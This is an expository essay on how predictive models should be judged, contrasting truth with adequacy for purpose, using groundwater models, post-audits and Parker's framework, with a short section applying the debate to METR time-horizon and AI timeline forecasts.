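# Adequacy for Purpose versus Truth as the Standard for Validating Predictive Models

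## Predictive models and the two standards for judging them

A predictive model is a simplified representation of part of the world that people use to work out what that part will do, or would do if conditions changed. Hydrologists build such models to estimate where contaminated groundwater will travel, climate scientists to estimate how far the Earth will warm, and a few forecasters to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do the work of the people who build it. Philosophers of science have long asked how good a model must be before anyone relies on it, and the question matters more because governments act on some of these results. One standard is whether the model is true, or at least accurate. A rival standard, which philosophers call adequacy for purpose, is whether the model will do the particular job its users have for it. This second standard owes much to an argument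 from the 1990s that nobody can ever show a model of a natural system to be true.

### What a numerical model consists of

The target of a model is the part of the world it represents. Suppose the target is a layer of water-bearing rock beneath a waste dump. A modeller begins with a conceptual model, which describes the important processes in words or a diagram. In this case, rain soaks in on the high ground, water seeps through the rock, and wells draw some of it off. A numerical model turns this description into equations. Bokulich and Oreskes explain in *Models in the Geosciences* (2017) that such equations are usually too complex to solve exactly, so a computer calculates an approximate solution.

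For groundwater the central equation is Darcy's law, which in its simplest form reads

q = K × (Δh / L)

Here q is the volume of water that crosses each square metre of rock in a day, Δh is the difference in water level between two points, and L is the distance between them. K, the hydraulic conductivity, measures how easily water passes through the rock. If the water level falls by one metre over 100 metres and K is 10 metres a day, then q is 0.1 cubic metres per square metre per day. K is a parameter, a number in the equations that the modeller must set before running the model. Rainfall, pumping rates and starting water levels are inputs, the data for a particular run.

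Modellers cannot measure K everywhere in a rock layer, but they can easily measure the water level in a well. They therefore calibrate the model by adjusting K, place by place, until the water levels it produces match those in the wells. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, say that scientists in their field commonly face this problem, knowing a model's output far better than they know what should go into it. Because a calibrated model matches its data partly through adjustment, the match is weaker evidence than success on data not used in calibration.

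Models also differ in how much mechanism they contain. Bokulich and Oreskes contrast two ways of modelling soil erosion. A black-box model fits an equation to past measurements of soil loss without representing the causes, while a process model represents the water running over the ground and the particles it dislodges. Many models mix the two. A black-box model can predict well, but it does not explain why its equation holds, so it gives little indication of when the equation will stop holding. The simplest AI forecasts, which continue a past trend into the future, are close to black-box models.

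### Open and closed systems

Oreskes and colleagues use an example to explain the difference between open and closed systems. A writer says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise her paper. It rains, but a friend visits and finds her out, so he concludes that her statement was false. Later he learns that she was out because her mother had died, and he sees that the statement was sincere but incomplete, since it made no allowance for an event that nobody had in mind. The writer's day is an open system because its course depends on influences that are not all known and that no one could list in advance.

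In a closed system, nothing outside the stated terms can make a difference. The clearest cases are formal ones, such as a proof in arithmetic, which no later event can invalidate because its validity depends only on the meanings of its symbols. Scientists can partly close a physical system in a laboratory, for instance by building a small river in a tank and controlling everything that flows into it. But Bokulich and Oreskes point out that the tank has effects of its own, since water near its walls may behave in ways that water in the real river does not.

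Aquifers, climates and economies are open systems, and so is the AI industry, where the pace of progress depends on investment, chip supply, new ideas and government decisions.

### Verification, validation and confirmation

Three words for testing a model recur throughout the debate, and people use two of them in conflicting ways.

"Verify" comes from the Latin *verus*, "true", and in the strict sense, to verify a model is to demonstrate that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues hold that this is possible only in a closed system.

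To validate something is to establish its legitimacy, as with a valid contract or a valid argument. In this sense, a model is valid if it is internally consistent and has no detectable flaws, which is a much weaker standard than truth. Official agencies have often used the word to mean more. Oreskes and colleagues cite the US Department of Energy, which defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which required a validated model to represent the actual processes well. Either definition would lead a reader to think that a validated model is correct.

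Confirmation is the weakest of the three. A model gains confirmation when observations agree with its consequences. The support is partial, because some observations may agree while others do not, and it grows with the number and variety of the observations. Oreskes and colleagues argue that what passes for verification or validation in practice is confirmation at best.

Engineers use "verification" and "validation" in a narrower and more attainable sense. For Sargent (1996), in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, verification means making sure that the computer program correctly carries out the modeller's conceptual model. A common check is to run the code on a problem simple enough to solve exactly and compare the answers. Validation, for Sargent, means showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended application within the range of conditions it was designed for. In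 one of his tests, a simulated queue with a single server should keep growing if customers arrive faster than the server can handle them. He adds that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that a model meant to answer several questions must be judged separately for each. He also reports that this judgement is most often made by the model's own developers.

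Verification, in the engineers' sense, is easier than validation. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify code and solutions with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. In the groundwater model, for example, a programmer can prove that the software solves Darcy's law correctly for any value of K without knowing whether the value used is right for the rock under the dump.

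The double usage has caused considerable confusion. Rykiel (1996) surveyed the literature on ecological models and found that some authors considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Much of that disagreement disappears once each side says what it means by validation. Showing that a model is false in many details refutes the claim that it is true, but the model may still be accurate enough for a stated use.

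The words also matter in law. Oreskes and colleagues describe the 1986 case Ohio v. EPA, which concerned a computer model used to set emission limits for power plants. A federal appeals court found the government liable because it had not tried to determine whether the model was reliable. If the law requires officials to test a model, they need to know what a successful test would establish.

### Accurate picture or working tool

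The first standard is representational accuracy, or how closely a model matches its target, regardless of how people use it. The ideal is a perfect and complete copy. Statistical practice often applies a milder form of this standard. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, described a tradition in which modelers seek the highest possible correlation between simulated and historical values and reject as invalid any model that falls below a threshold. He called such measures "absolute" because they do not account for the context in which people will use the model.

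The second standard, adequacy for purpose, judges a model by whether it suits its intended use. In *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker asks, "Can the model be used to do the job?" The answer depends on the goal, who uses the model, how they use it, and in what circumstances.

A metro map can do poorly on truth and well on adequacy for purpose. The usual design straightens the lines, spaces the stations evenly and leaves out most of what lies above ground. It gets distances wrong, and often directions too, but it is excellent for a passenger who wants to know which line to take and where to change. A surveyor's map of the same tunnels, correct to the metre, would serve that passenger worse, because the lines in the city centre would be too crowded to read on a moving train.

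The metro map is still accurate about some things. It shows the stations in the right order and the interchanges in the right places, which passengers need to plan a journey. Under adequacy for purpose, the map's use determines which kinds of accuracy matter, so a map that is adequate for planning a train journey may be inadequate for other uses. A visitor who uses it to decide whether to walk between two stations may ride three stops, with a change, to reach a place five minutes away on foot.

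Scientists distort their models for similar reasons. The US Army Corps of Engineers built a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay at a horizontal scale of 1:1,000 and a vertical scale of 1:100, which makes the water ten times too deep for its width. At a uniform scale of 1:1,000, ten metres of water would be only one centimetre deep. Bokulich and Oreskes explain that scaling down uniformly can let forces that hardly matter in nature dominate the model. They remark that modellers sometimes make parts of a model less accurate in order to reach more accurate conclusions.

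The choice of standard also affects how far a model's past success justifies trusting it. If observations confirm the model as a whole, its users may feel entitled to trust whatever else it produces. Parker thinks this often leads to misplaced confidence, because most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, and those assumptions may be harmless in one use but cause serious errors in another. For example, years of successful train journeys are excellent evidence that a metro map shows the connections correctly, but they provide no evidence about walking distances.

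### Models that forecast AI

Timeline models estimate when AI will reach a stated capability, and takeoff models estimate how fast AI will improve once it does much of AI research. Some models do both. The best-known example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. It estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones, from fully automating coding to far surpassing the best humans at virtually every mental task.

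Many of these forecasts draw on a measure called the time horizon, which the AI evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the AI on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model was about 110 minutes.

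The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI works unattended. The AI often finishes such a task several times faster than a person would. A company also can't necessarily hand over every task that takes a person less than two hours. METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

The forecasts often refer to two milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company is likely to face either choice in so stark a form, so observers may disagree about whether AI has reached a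 milestone even after it has done so.

Governments have reason to want such dates, because laws, treaties and secure data centres take years to put in place, and officials could use a credible forecast to see how many years they have. The forecasts have also moved closer to policy. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, stated that its goal was predictive accuracy and that it recommended nothing. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development, and called on that basis for an urgent pause or slowdown. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One, a military affairs publication, in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might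 be a year away.

Others read the evidence differently. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts imply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half. He concludes that, whatever the exact figure, a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

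## Why models of open systems cannot be verified

By the early 1990s, many papers in the earth sciences described numerical models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes and colleagues found such claims especially common where public policy was at stake, as in research on Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the proposed storage site for high-level nuclear waste. They argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system. Their reasons come from logic and the nature of field data, so they apply to good models as much as to bad ones.

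### Why a numerical model is never closed

A model's prediction has the form "if p, then q", such as "if these equations and inputs are right, the water in this well will fall by two metres." The prediction is certain only in a closed system. The purely mathematical components of a numerical model are closed, and engineers can check them against exact solutions. Oreskes and colleagues prefer to call this check "bench-marking" rather than verification, because the computed and exact solutions may agree perfectly even when the equation fits the rock badly. People also build numerical models for cases that have no exact solutions, where this check is impossible.

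Once a modeller applies the code to a real site, the system is open. Besides hydraulic conductivity, a groundwater model needs values for porosity (the share of the rock that is open space) and several other properties, which hydrologists have measured at only a few points. Most of these measurements describe a volume of rock much smaller than one cell of the model, which may be metres or kilometres across, and the relation between values at the two scales is uncertain. More drilling helps only up to a point, since closely spaced boreholes may change the way water moves through the rock, and perfect knowledge of the rock would require digging it all up.

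The data depend on assumptions too. Geochemists who model reactions between water and rock commonly assume that the minerals have reached equilibrium with the water, because data on reaction rates are rarely available, but many rocks contain evidence against this. Even a measurement of a mineral's composition depends on corrections for interference inside the instrument.

Adding processes to a model to make it more realistic can also make its predictions less certain. Oreskes called this a "complexity paradox" in a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. Each added process brings parameters that someone must estimate. She cites O'Neill's 1973 analysis of ecological models, in which extra variables reduced the bias from any single one, but the measurement errors accumulated and increased the uncertainty of the predictions. Users may still trust the bigger model more because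 it looks more realistic.

### What a test can show

When a model's predictions disagree with measurements, something in the model is wrong, but its central idea may be sound. Every test relies on auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions that connect a theory to a measurement. Oreskes gives the example of Copernicus, whose theory that the Earth circles the Sun implied that the stars should appear to shift slightly between winter and summer. Astronomers looked for the shift and found none, and many rejected the theory. The mistake was in an auxiliary hypothesis, that the stars were close enough for the instruments of the time to detect the shift.

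Agreement between model and data is harder to interpret. The writer in the earlier example promised to stay at home and revise her paper if it rained. This time her friend finds her at her desk and concludes that it is raining. But the weather may be fine, and she may have decided that the paper mattered more. Logicians call his mistake affirming the consequent, which means inferring p from q because p leads to q. A modeller who treats a match with the data as proof of the model makes the same mistake. Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, agreed well with observation for centuries before astronomers gave it up.

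Oreskes and colleagues acknowledge that this point applies to every scientific hypothesis. It rules out proof, but evidence can still make a hypothesis more probable. Wendy Parker has since objected, however, that no evidence can confirm a model its makers know to be false. Logic alone gives no more reason to distrust a groundwater model than to distrust any other hypothesis. The specific reasons to distrust one are that other models may fit the same data equally well and may behave quite differently in conditions nobody has observed.

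### Two aquifers with the same water levels

Scientists call this problem non-uniqueness, and philosophers call it underdetermination. A simple aquifer shows how serious it can be.

In a simple example, a long ridge lies above a layer of water-bearing rock 20 metres thick throughout. Rain soaks in evenly at a rate w, called the recharge, and the water flows away on both sides of a divide under the crest. Once the flow is steady, all the water that soaks in between the divide and a point x metres away must pass that point, so the flow there is w × x for each metre along the ridge.

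Darcy's law gives the same flow as the slope of the water level multiplied by T, the transmissivity, which is the hydraulic conductivity times the thickness of the layer. The slope at x is therefore (w / T) × x. Adding up the slopes from the divide outwards gives the total fall in the water level:

fall = (w / T) × x² / 2

The water level depends on recharge and transmissivity only through their ratio. Suppose the recharge is 0.2 metres a year and the transmissivity is 73,000 square metres a year. At 1,000 metres from the divide, the water stands about 1.4 metres lower than at the divide. Doubling both recharge and transmissivity leaves the water level unchanged there and at every other point. A modeller who calibrates to water levels therefore cannot tell the two aquifers apart, however many wells supply the data.

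The speed of the water is another matter. Water moves only through the pores, so its speed at x is the flow divided by the thickness b and the porosity n, or w × x / (n × b). The water speeds up as it moves away from the divide, and the time it takes to travel from x₁ to x₂ is

t = (n × b / w) × ln(x₂ / x₁)

With a porosity of 0.25, the first factor is 0.25 × 20 / 0.2, or 25 years. The distance grows tenfold from 100 metres to 1,000 metres, and the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the journey takes about 25 × 2.3, or 58 years. Doubling the recharge halves this to about 29 years.

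Suppose that a waste dump lies 100 metres from the divide and a village well lies at 1,000 metres, and that the pollution moves at the speed of the water. If the law requires the well to stay clean for 50 years, only one version of the model predicts that it will, although both match every measured water level.

A pumping test would settle the matter. Engineers draw water from one well and watch the levels around it, which gives an estimate of transmissivity that does not depend on recharge. Non-uniqueness thus often comes from a shortage of the right data, and modellers can reduce it. Oreskes and colleagues are more pessimistic about cases where two models match in everything anyone can observe, because modellers can then choose between them only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or political preference. In their own historical example, however, continental drift and vanished land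 bridges explained the similar animals of Africa and South America equally well only until the theory of plate tectonics won acceptance.

Modellers have far more freedom with real aquifers than with this one, because conductivity varies from place to place. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, reached the same conclusion about calibration from three American cases: the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and the upper Coachella Valley in California. Similarly, in AI forecasting, different growth curves can fit the same past data.

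### Errors that cancel

Two mistakes in a model can offset each other and make a faulty model appear correct. This happened in the Blue River basin, a heavily irrigated part of south-eastern Nebraska. In 1965 hydrologists used an electric analog model, a circuit in which current represents water flow, to forecast how far water levels would fall by 1982. The US Geological Survey's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes the forecast and measured declines as somewhat similar in size. But farmers had pumped much more water than the forecasters had assumed. With the true pumping figures, the model would have predicted much greater declines than occurred.

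The forecast came out roughly right because the hydrologists had also underestimated how much water the rock releases as levels fall and how much the wells would draw from other sources, such as streams. Alley and Emery (1986), who checked the forecast in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, judge it more harshly, saying that it overestimated the declines. On either account, water levels alone would not have revealed the errors. Alley and Emery also found some evidence that pumping had reduced streamflow more than the model predicted, so anyone who relied on the model to protect the streams would have fared worse than someone interested only in wells.

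### Forced agreement with the data

To avoid fooling themselves, modellers normally divide the measurements into two parts, calibrate the model on one and test it on the other. Some hydrologists called this test verification. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually fails the test at first, and the modeller then adjusts the parameters until the model fits the second part too. The second part has then been used for calibration as well, so no independent data remain.

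They call the result "forced empirical adequacy", adapting a term from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. He held that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning that they fit what people can observe, whether or not they are true. A calibrated model's adequacy is forced because the model fits only through repeated adjustment and will need more when new data arrive. They ask readers to consider how differently the public would react to a nuclear waste site if its model were labeled this way instead of "verified".

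A model that genuinely matches past data may still not match future data. An input error whose effect is too small to notice in twenty years of records can cause a large error in a thousand-year prediction. The system may also change, as aquifers do when farmers drill new wells or the climate becomes drier.

### How groundwater forecasts turned out

Hydrologists can check these worries with a post-audit, in which they compare an old forecast with measurements after its date has passed. In *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model*, Konikow (1986) examined a model of two river basins in central Arizona. The model was calibrated on data from 1923 to 1964 and used to predict changes in water level from 1965 to 1974. Its predictions correlated poorly with measurements from 77 wells. The predicted declines exceeded the real ones by an average of 73 feet (22 metres), with a standard deviation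 of 47 feet.

The model's users had put in the wrong figure for future pumping, and that mistake was large enough to explain the average error in the predictions. But if pumping were the only cause, the predictions should have been worst where the pumping figures were worst, and Konikow found no such pattern. He suspected flaws in the model itself, such as treating a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignoring subsidence, the sinking of the land as water drains out. For nearby Avra Valley, *Postaudit of head and transmissivity estimates and ground-water flow models* (Hanson, 1996) estimated that leaving out subsidence could add errors of more than 40 feet to simulations running to 2025.

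A model of the Arkansas River valley in Colorado was based on only one year of data, from 1971 to 1972. Person and Konikow (1986), in *Recalibration and predictive reliability of a solute-transport model*, found that it predicted water levels well through 1982 but not salinity. Even after they improved the model, repeating the single year of data gave an average salinity for 1982 that was about 10% too low. Using the actual changes in the river's salinity brought the error within 3%. They concluded that one year of data was enough to calibrate the model for water levels, but that calibrating it for salinity required at least four years.

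Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five post-audits, by Konikow's group and others, in which no model had predicted the future accurately. Modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to foresee a change in it, and several had calibrated on records too short to include the full range of conditions. USGS adds that processes too weak to notice when people pump little water can become important when they pump a lot. Data from the years before heavy development may therefore be of little use for predicting the years after it, which are usually the ones planners care about.

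Five studies are a small, non-random sample, and "accurately" doesn't specify how much error a user could tolerate. Engineers at a military ammunition plant used a groundwater model to design a system of wells that would contain polluted water. *A post audit of a model-designed ground water extraction system* reports that, about a year after start-up, water levels had changed less than predicted, and the original estimates of the rock's properties were wrong by a factor of two to five. The wells still contained the polluted water over the whole required area.

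### What models are good for

Oreskes and colleagues concluded that the primary value of models is heuristic, meaning that they help people decide what to investigate next. A modeller can vary one input at a time to see which affects the result most, and so learn where new measurements would be most useful. A model can also strengthen a hypothesis that already has support from elsewhere, or expose a discrepancy in another model. They thought models most useful for challenging accepted views, and warned scientists to be suspicious when asked to validate a result chosen in advance. Where public safety is at stake, they said the modeller must show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence ends.

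They added that the same was no doubt true of many biological, economic and "artificial intelligence models". The argument also applies to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because the AI industry is an open system, although in 1994 the phrase almost certainly did not refer to such forecasts.

### Replies from modellers

Some hydrologists thought the critics had gone too far. Andréassian (2023), in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, reviews a dispute that began in 1992, when Ghislain de Marsily and two colleagues answered Konikow and Bredehoeft. De Marsily's group pointed out that groundwater models rest on the conservation of mass and Darcy's law, and that no one seriously expects to overturn the first or to find the second badly wrong in most applications. The doubtful parts are the parameters and the shape of the rock layers. Testing a model on data not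 used to calibrate it increases confidence in those parts, even if it never yields certainty. This is a good answer to anyone who treats all of a model's assumptions as equally doubtful, but the two aquifers above obey both laws perfectly and still differ by 29 years.

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, avoided the impossibility claim by using "validation" much as Sargent does, to mean showing that a model is good enough for its intended use. He required the modeller to specify the purpose, performance criteria and context before testing. He agreed that no such test can establish the scientific theory inside a model. By his definition, a water company could validate either version of the ridge aquifer model for estimating present water levels between its wells, but neither for estimating when pollution will arrive.

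Oreskes and colleagues had already objected to a similar proposal from scientists working on Yucca Mountain, who suggested that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in their case compliance with federal regulations. That leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had suggested that if no model could meet a performance criterion, people should replace the criterion with a more plausible one that was still acceptable. Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. Rykiel's rule that modellers state their criteria in advance makes it harder to lower the standard quietly after a failure, but it does not settle who should set it.

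Another reply came from physics. In *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) called the 1994 claim "hardly news", since statisticians have long taught that a test can reject a hypothesis but never prove it. They proposed treating validation as a gradual build-up of trust, in which passing a new kind of test adds more trust than repeating an old one. They also compared the claim with mathematical results which imply that the exact future of most complex systems is unpredictable. They said those results have basically no practical value, because physicists want only approximate answers about large-scale properties. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

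The comparison works where small-scale details average out, but in Arizona they did not. The 73-foot error was already an average over 77 wells, and a single wrong assumption about total pumping could explain it. When a system depends heavily on a few human decisions, its overall behavior may be no easier to predict than its details.

Oreskes (1998), in *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, proposed replacing the word "validation" with "evaluation", which does not presuppose a favourable result. She used models of lead in the environment to distinguish several sources of uncertainty. Scientists do not fully understand how the body processes lead, and they cannot easily measure how much a particular child swallows. They may also use measurements of many children at one moment to represent one child's exposure over years, and assume that conditions will stay stable. She admitted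 that changing the word removes none of these uncertainties, but wrote that "calling a model validated does not make it valid". The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) adopted her term. Andréassian thinks that "validation" is too well established to replace.

### Which parts of the argument survive

Nobody can prove a model true, as Rykiel and Sornette and colleagues both accept. This doesn't help much in choosing between models, because it applies equally to all of them. Non-uniqueness, forced agreement and change in the system matter more in practice, since they affect some models and some uses much more than others, and modellers can test for them.

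The hydrologist Vít Klemeš had set out such tests in 1986. In one demanding test, the modeller calibrates the model on dry years and tests it on wet ones. In a harder one, the model must also work in a neighbouring river basin. These tests resemble real prediction more closely than an ordinary split of the data. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he had expected modellers to avoid them, because those with a model to sell knew it would fail them.

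The conclusion that models are chiefly heuristic goes further than the evidence. The engineers at the ammunition plant relied on a model's prediction and achieved what they wanted, and the Colorado model gave good estimates of water levels for a decade. In her later essay, Oreskes herself recommended short-range predictions for testing models and "what if" scenarios for comparing courses of action. She advised against long-range predictions of a single definite outcome, which are likely to be wrong and may damage scientists' credibility.

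## What it means for a model to be adequate for a purpose

Parker objected to Oreskes and colleagues that no evidence can confirm a model its makers know to be false. If she is right, a successful test must support some claim other than that the model is true. In *Model Evaluation*, she proposes the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

### What a good match confirms

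The builders of the San Francisco Bay model knew that its water was ten times too deep for its width. A match between currents in the model and in the bay would not make it more likely that the real bay has those proportions. That hypothesis started with a probability of zero, and evidence multiplies the probability a hypothesis already has, so it stays at zero. But the match could make it more likely that the model predicts currents well enough for a practical decision, such as where to put a sewage outfall.

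Parker adds that on some philosophical accounts a model is an object or a structure, and so is neither true nor false. This view is easier to accept for a physical model, such as a basin of water, than for a set of equations, but her argument does not depend on it. She accepts that modellers can usefully test other claims, such as that a model resembles its target in one respect or that a doubtful assumption is roughly right. She thinks the ultimate aim of these tests is to learn what the model is good for.

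The idea is older than Parker's article. She cites earlier advocates, including Rykiel and the ecologist Hal Caswell, who wrote about "the validation problem" in 1976. The National Research Council's 2007 report described evaluation as deciding whether and when a model suits its intended purpose. Parker applied the idea to climate models in 2009 and found it easier to judge whether a model reveals possible futures than whether it predicts the actual one to within a stated margin of error.

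These authors said little about what makes a model adequate. In *All models are wrong, some are useful… but how do you know?*, Nicolaidis Lindqvist, Collste and colleagues find broad agreement that simulation models must be fit for purpose, but considerable ambiguity about what that means.

### Success once and success as a rule

Parker uses "purpose" to mean a goal. Scientists mostly use models to predict, explain or teach. Even when the goal is practical, such as protecting a town from floods, the model usually contributes by supplying knowledge. People often state goals vaguely, in which case the evaluator must first decide what would count as success. For example, two scientists with different views of explanation may disagree about whether a model explains how a drug acts on the brain, even if they agree on everything the model predicts. A goal can also restrict how the user reaches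 it, as when the goal is to predict an event for roughly the right reasons.

Parker gives two definitions of adequacy. In both, M is the model and P is the purpose.

- M is adequate for P in an instance of use if and only if using M in that instance results in the achievement of P.
- M is adequate for P in a type of use if and only if, in instances of that type, the user of M is very likely to achieve P.

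An instance is a single use of a model by a particular person, with a particular method, at one time and place. In Parker's example, a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950. She correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate in that instance, even if she would often reach wrong conclusions when using it similarly to explain other changes in the climate.

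Parker illustrates adequacy for a type of use with a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to predict whether the surge at certain places on the coast will exceed a hazardous level in the next 48 hours. They follow their usual method, with working computers and a climate like today's. The model is adequate for this type of use if, whenever they use it in this way, they are very likely to predict correctly. Parker does not specify a probability, since it may depend on how much is at stake. The definition concerns what would happen if people used the model, so a model can be adequate for a type of use that nobody has yet tried.

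The two definitions give different results when a forecast succeeds by luck. On the US Geological Survey's account, the Blue River forecast was adequate in that instance for anyone who wanted only a rough figure for 1982, but its errors might not cancel in the next basin. Parker thinks luck is unlikely to explain success across a broad type of use. A model that almost always works probably has features that make it work. Someone deciding whether to rely on a new forecast needs adequacy across a type of use, because they cannot know in advance which instances will be lucky.

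She also distinguishes adequacy in practice from adequacy in principle. A surge model might work well for highly competent forecasters using an ideal method but still be inadequate for the office that runs it.

### Degrees of fitness

A model is either adequate for a purpose or not, but fitness, as Parker defines it, comes in degrees. The evaluator ranks the possible achievements from the least that would be acceptable to the most that anyone wants. A model is fitter if it is adequate for a higher-ranked achievement.

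Her example is the goal of increasing Illinois high school students' knowledge of world geography. Suppose the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 points on a test. One teaching model raises scores by at least 5 points in almost every class, and another by at least 10. Both are adequate for the purpose, but the second is fitter for it.

Fitness in this sense differs from average performance. A third model might raise scores by 30 points in half the classes and do nothing in the rest. Its average gain would be 15 points, but it would not be adequate for raising a given class's scores by even 5, because that class would have only an even chance of any gain. A school board that cared about the state average might reasonably choose this model, but it would then have a different purpose, which it should state before anyone evaluates the models.

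Some goals are either achieved or not, with no degrees of success, such as when a model is built to identify the source of an unusual contaminant in a river.

### The problem space

Under these definitions, adequacy depends on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. Parker calls these the dimensions of a "problem space", and an adequate model is a solution within that space. Her examples include models that fail on each of the first four.

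| Dimension | Model and goal | Why the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A climate model, for learning how the movement of ocean water will change as greenhouse gases increase | The model treats the ocean as a slab with no internal movement |
| User | A set of equations, for explaining something | The equations are very accurate, but too complex for users to pick out the explanation |
| Method | A computer model, for making a prediction | A simplification in the model magnifies common errors in the estimated starting conditions |
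| Circumstances | A physical model, for teaching | The model is so sensitive that vibration in its surroundings disrupts it |

Each verdict also depends on the goal. For example, the climate model in the first row might be adequate for a quick estimate of how much the sea surface will warm.

How a model should represent its target also depends on the user and the method. More accurate equations would not help people who cannot follow the ones they have. The forecaster in the third row could succeed with the same model by finding a better way to estimate the starting conditions, so the remedy for an inadequate model is not always a better model.

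These constraints rarely lead to a single design. Parker imagines two scientists who want to know whether a new drug will relieve certain symptoms better than an existing one. One gives the drug to animals, and the other simulates how its molecules bind to molecules involved in the disease. Both models may be adequate, though they have almost nothing in common. *Fit-for-purpose environmental modeling* (2022) recommends that modellers define their requirements first and use them to choose the model's type, its scale and the processes it includes.

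### Evidence from a model's design and parts

Parker describes four kinds of evidence about whether a model is adequate. One is how its makers built it. This evidence can be decisive. Anyone who learns that a model has a slab ocean can reject it for studying the movement of ocean water without running any tests. Favourable facts about design usually prove less. If a species of mouse shares the relevant biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the local laboratory, researchers have some reason to think it will show whether a drug works in people, but they still have to find out whether it does.

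Evaluators can also test the parts of a model separately. Engineers sometimes set an error limit for each part in advance, such as 5% of the observed values. But a part can fail such a test without making the whole model inadequate, because an error elsewhere in the model may offset its error.

Suppose an energy company predicts the output of a wind farm with a two-part model. The first part overestimates the wind speed by 10%. In moderate winds, a turbine's power rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so this error alone would make the predicted output about 33% too high (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). The second part converts wind speed into power and underestimates the power by 25% at every speed. The two errors nearly cancel, since 1.33 × 0.75 is about 1. The model therefore predicts output accurately on moderate days, even though its first part fails the 5% test.

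In strong winds the errors no longer cancel. The turbines are already at their maximum output, so overestimating the wind doesn't raise the predicted output, and the prediction is 25% too low. If the company's engineers corrected only the wind speeds, the model would become less accurate overall, because its predictions for moderate days would be 25% too low as well.

An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how a model succeeds before deciding what its parts should look like. The wind farm model's wind speeds should match the measured ones if it works because all its errors are small, but should differ from them if it works because large errors cancel. Parker contrasts this with judging accuracy for its own sake, where an evaluator can check one feature at a time and a closer match is always better. Users may also correct errors outside the model, as weather forecasters do when they adjust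 a model's output for known biases.

In the ridge aquifer, errors in recharge and transmissivity can cancel in the same way. The calibrated model is therefore adequate for predicting water levels while conditions stay the same, but not for predicting travel times.

### Direct and indirect tests

In a direct test, people use the model for its intended purpose, in the intended way, and count how often they succeed. The energy company could compare a sample of its predictions with the power the turbines produced. Parker notes that the strength of this evidence depends on the size of the sample and on whether the cases were unusually easy or hard.

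A small sample of tests can make an inadequate model look adequate. Suppose the company needs a model that succeeds at least 95% of the time, but its model succeeds only 80% of the time. If the test days are independent, that model still has about an 11% chance of passing ten tests in a row (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11) and about a 0.1% chance of passing thirty. Even thirty successes would be weak evidence of adequacy if they all came from days of moderate wind.

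A user can learn whether a model is adequate in a single instance by waiting to see what happens. This works well for a forecast of tomorrow's wind power, but it does not help someone who must act on a forecast long before its date arrives.

Some direct tests of a model are undesirable, and others are impossible. It would be dangerous to let a nuclear reactor leak just to check a model of how radioactive material spreads. Climate scientists run their models under several scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, and at most one will happen, so observations can't directly test the models' predictions for the others.

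Scientists then have to rely on indirect tests, which examine how the model performs in other uses. They might check the reactor model against measurements of other materials that spread in other places. If those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, success gives only weak support. A poor result can also be weak evidence against a model. For example, a weather model may perform worse in a trial than in normal operation because the testers had fewer observations to estimate the starting conditions from. Parker admits that evaluators often find it hard to say how much success in one use counts towards another.

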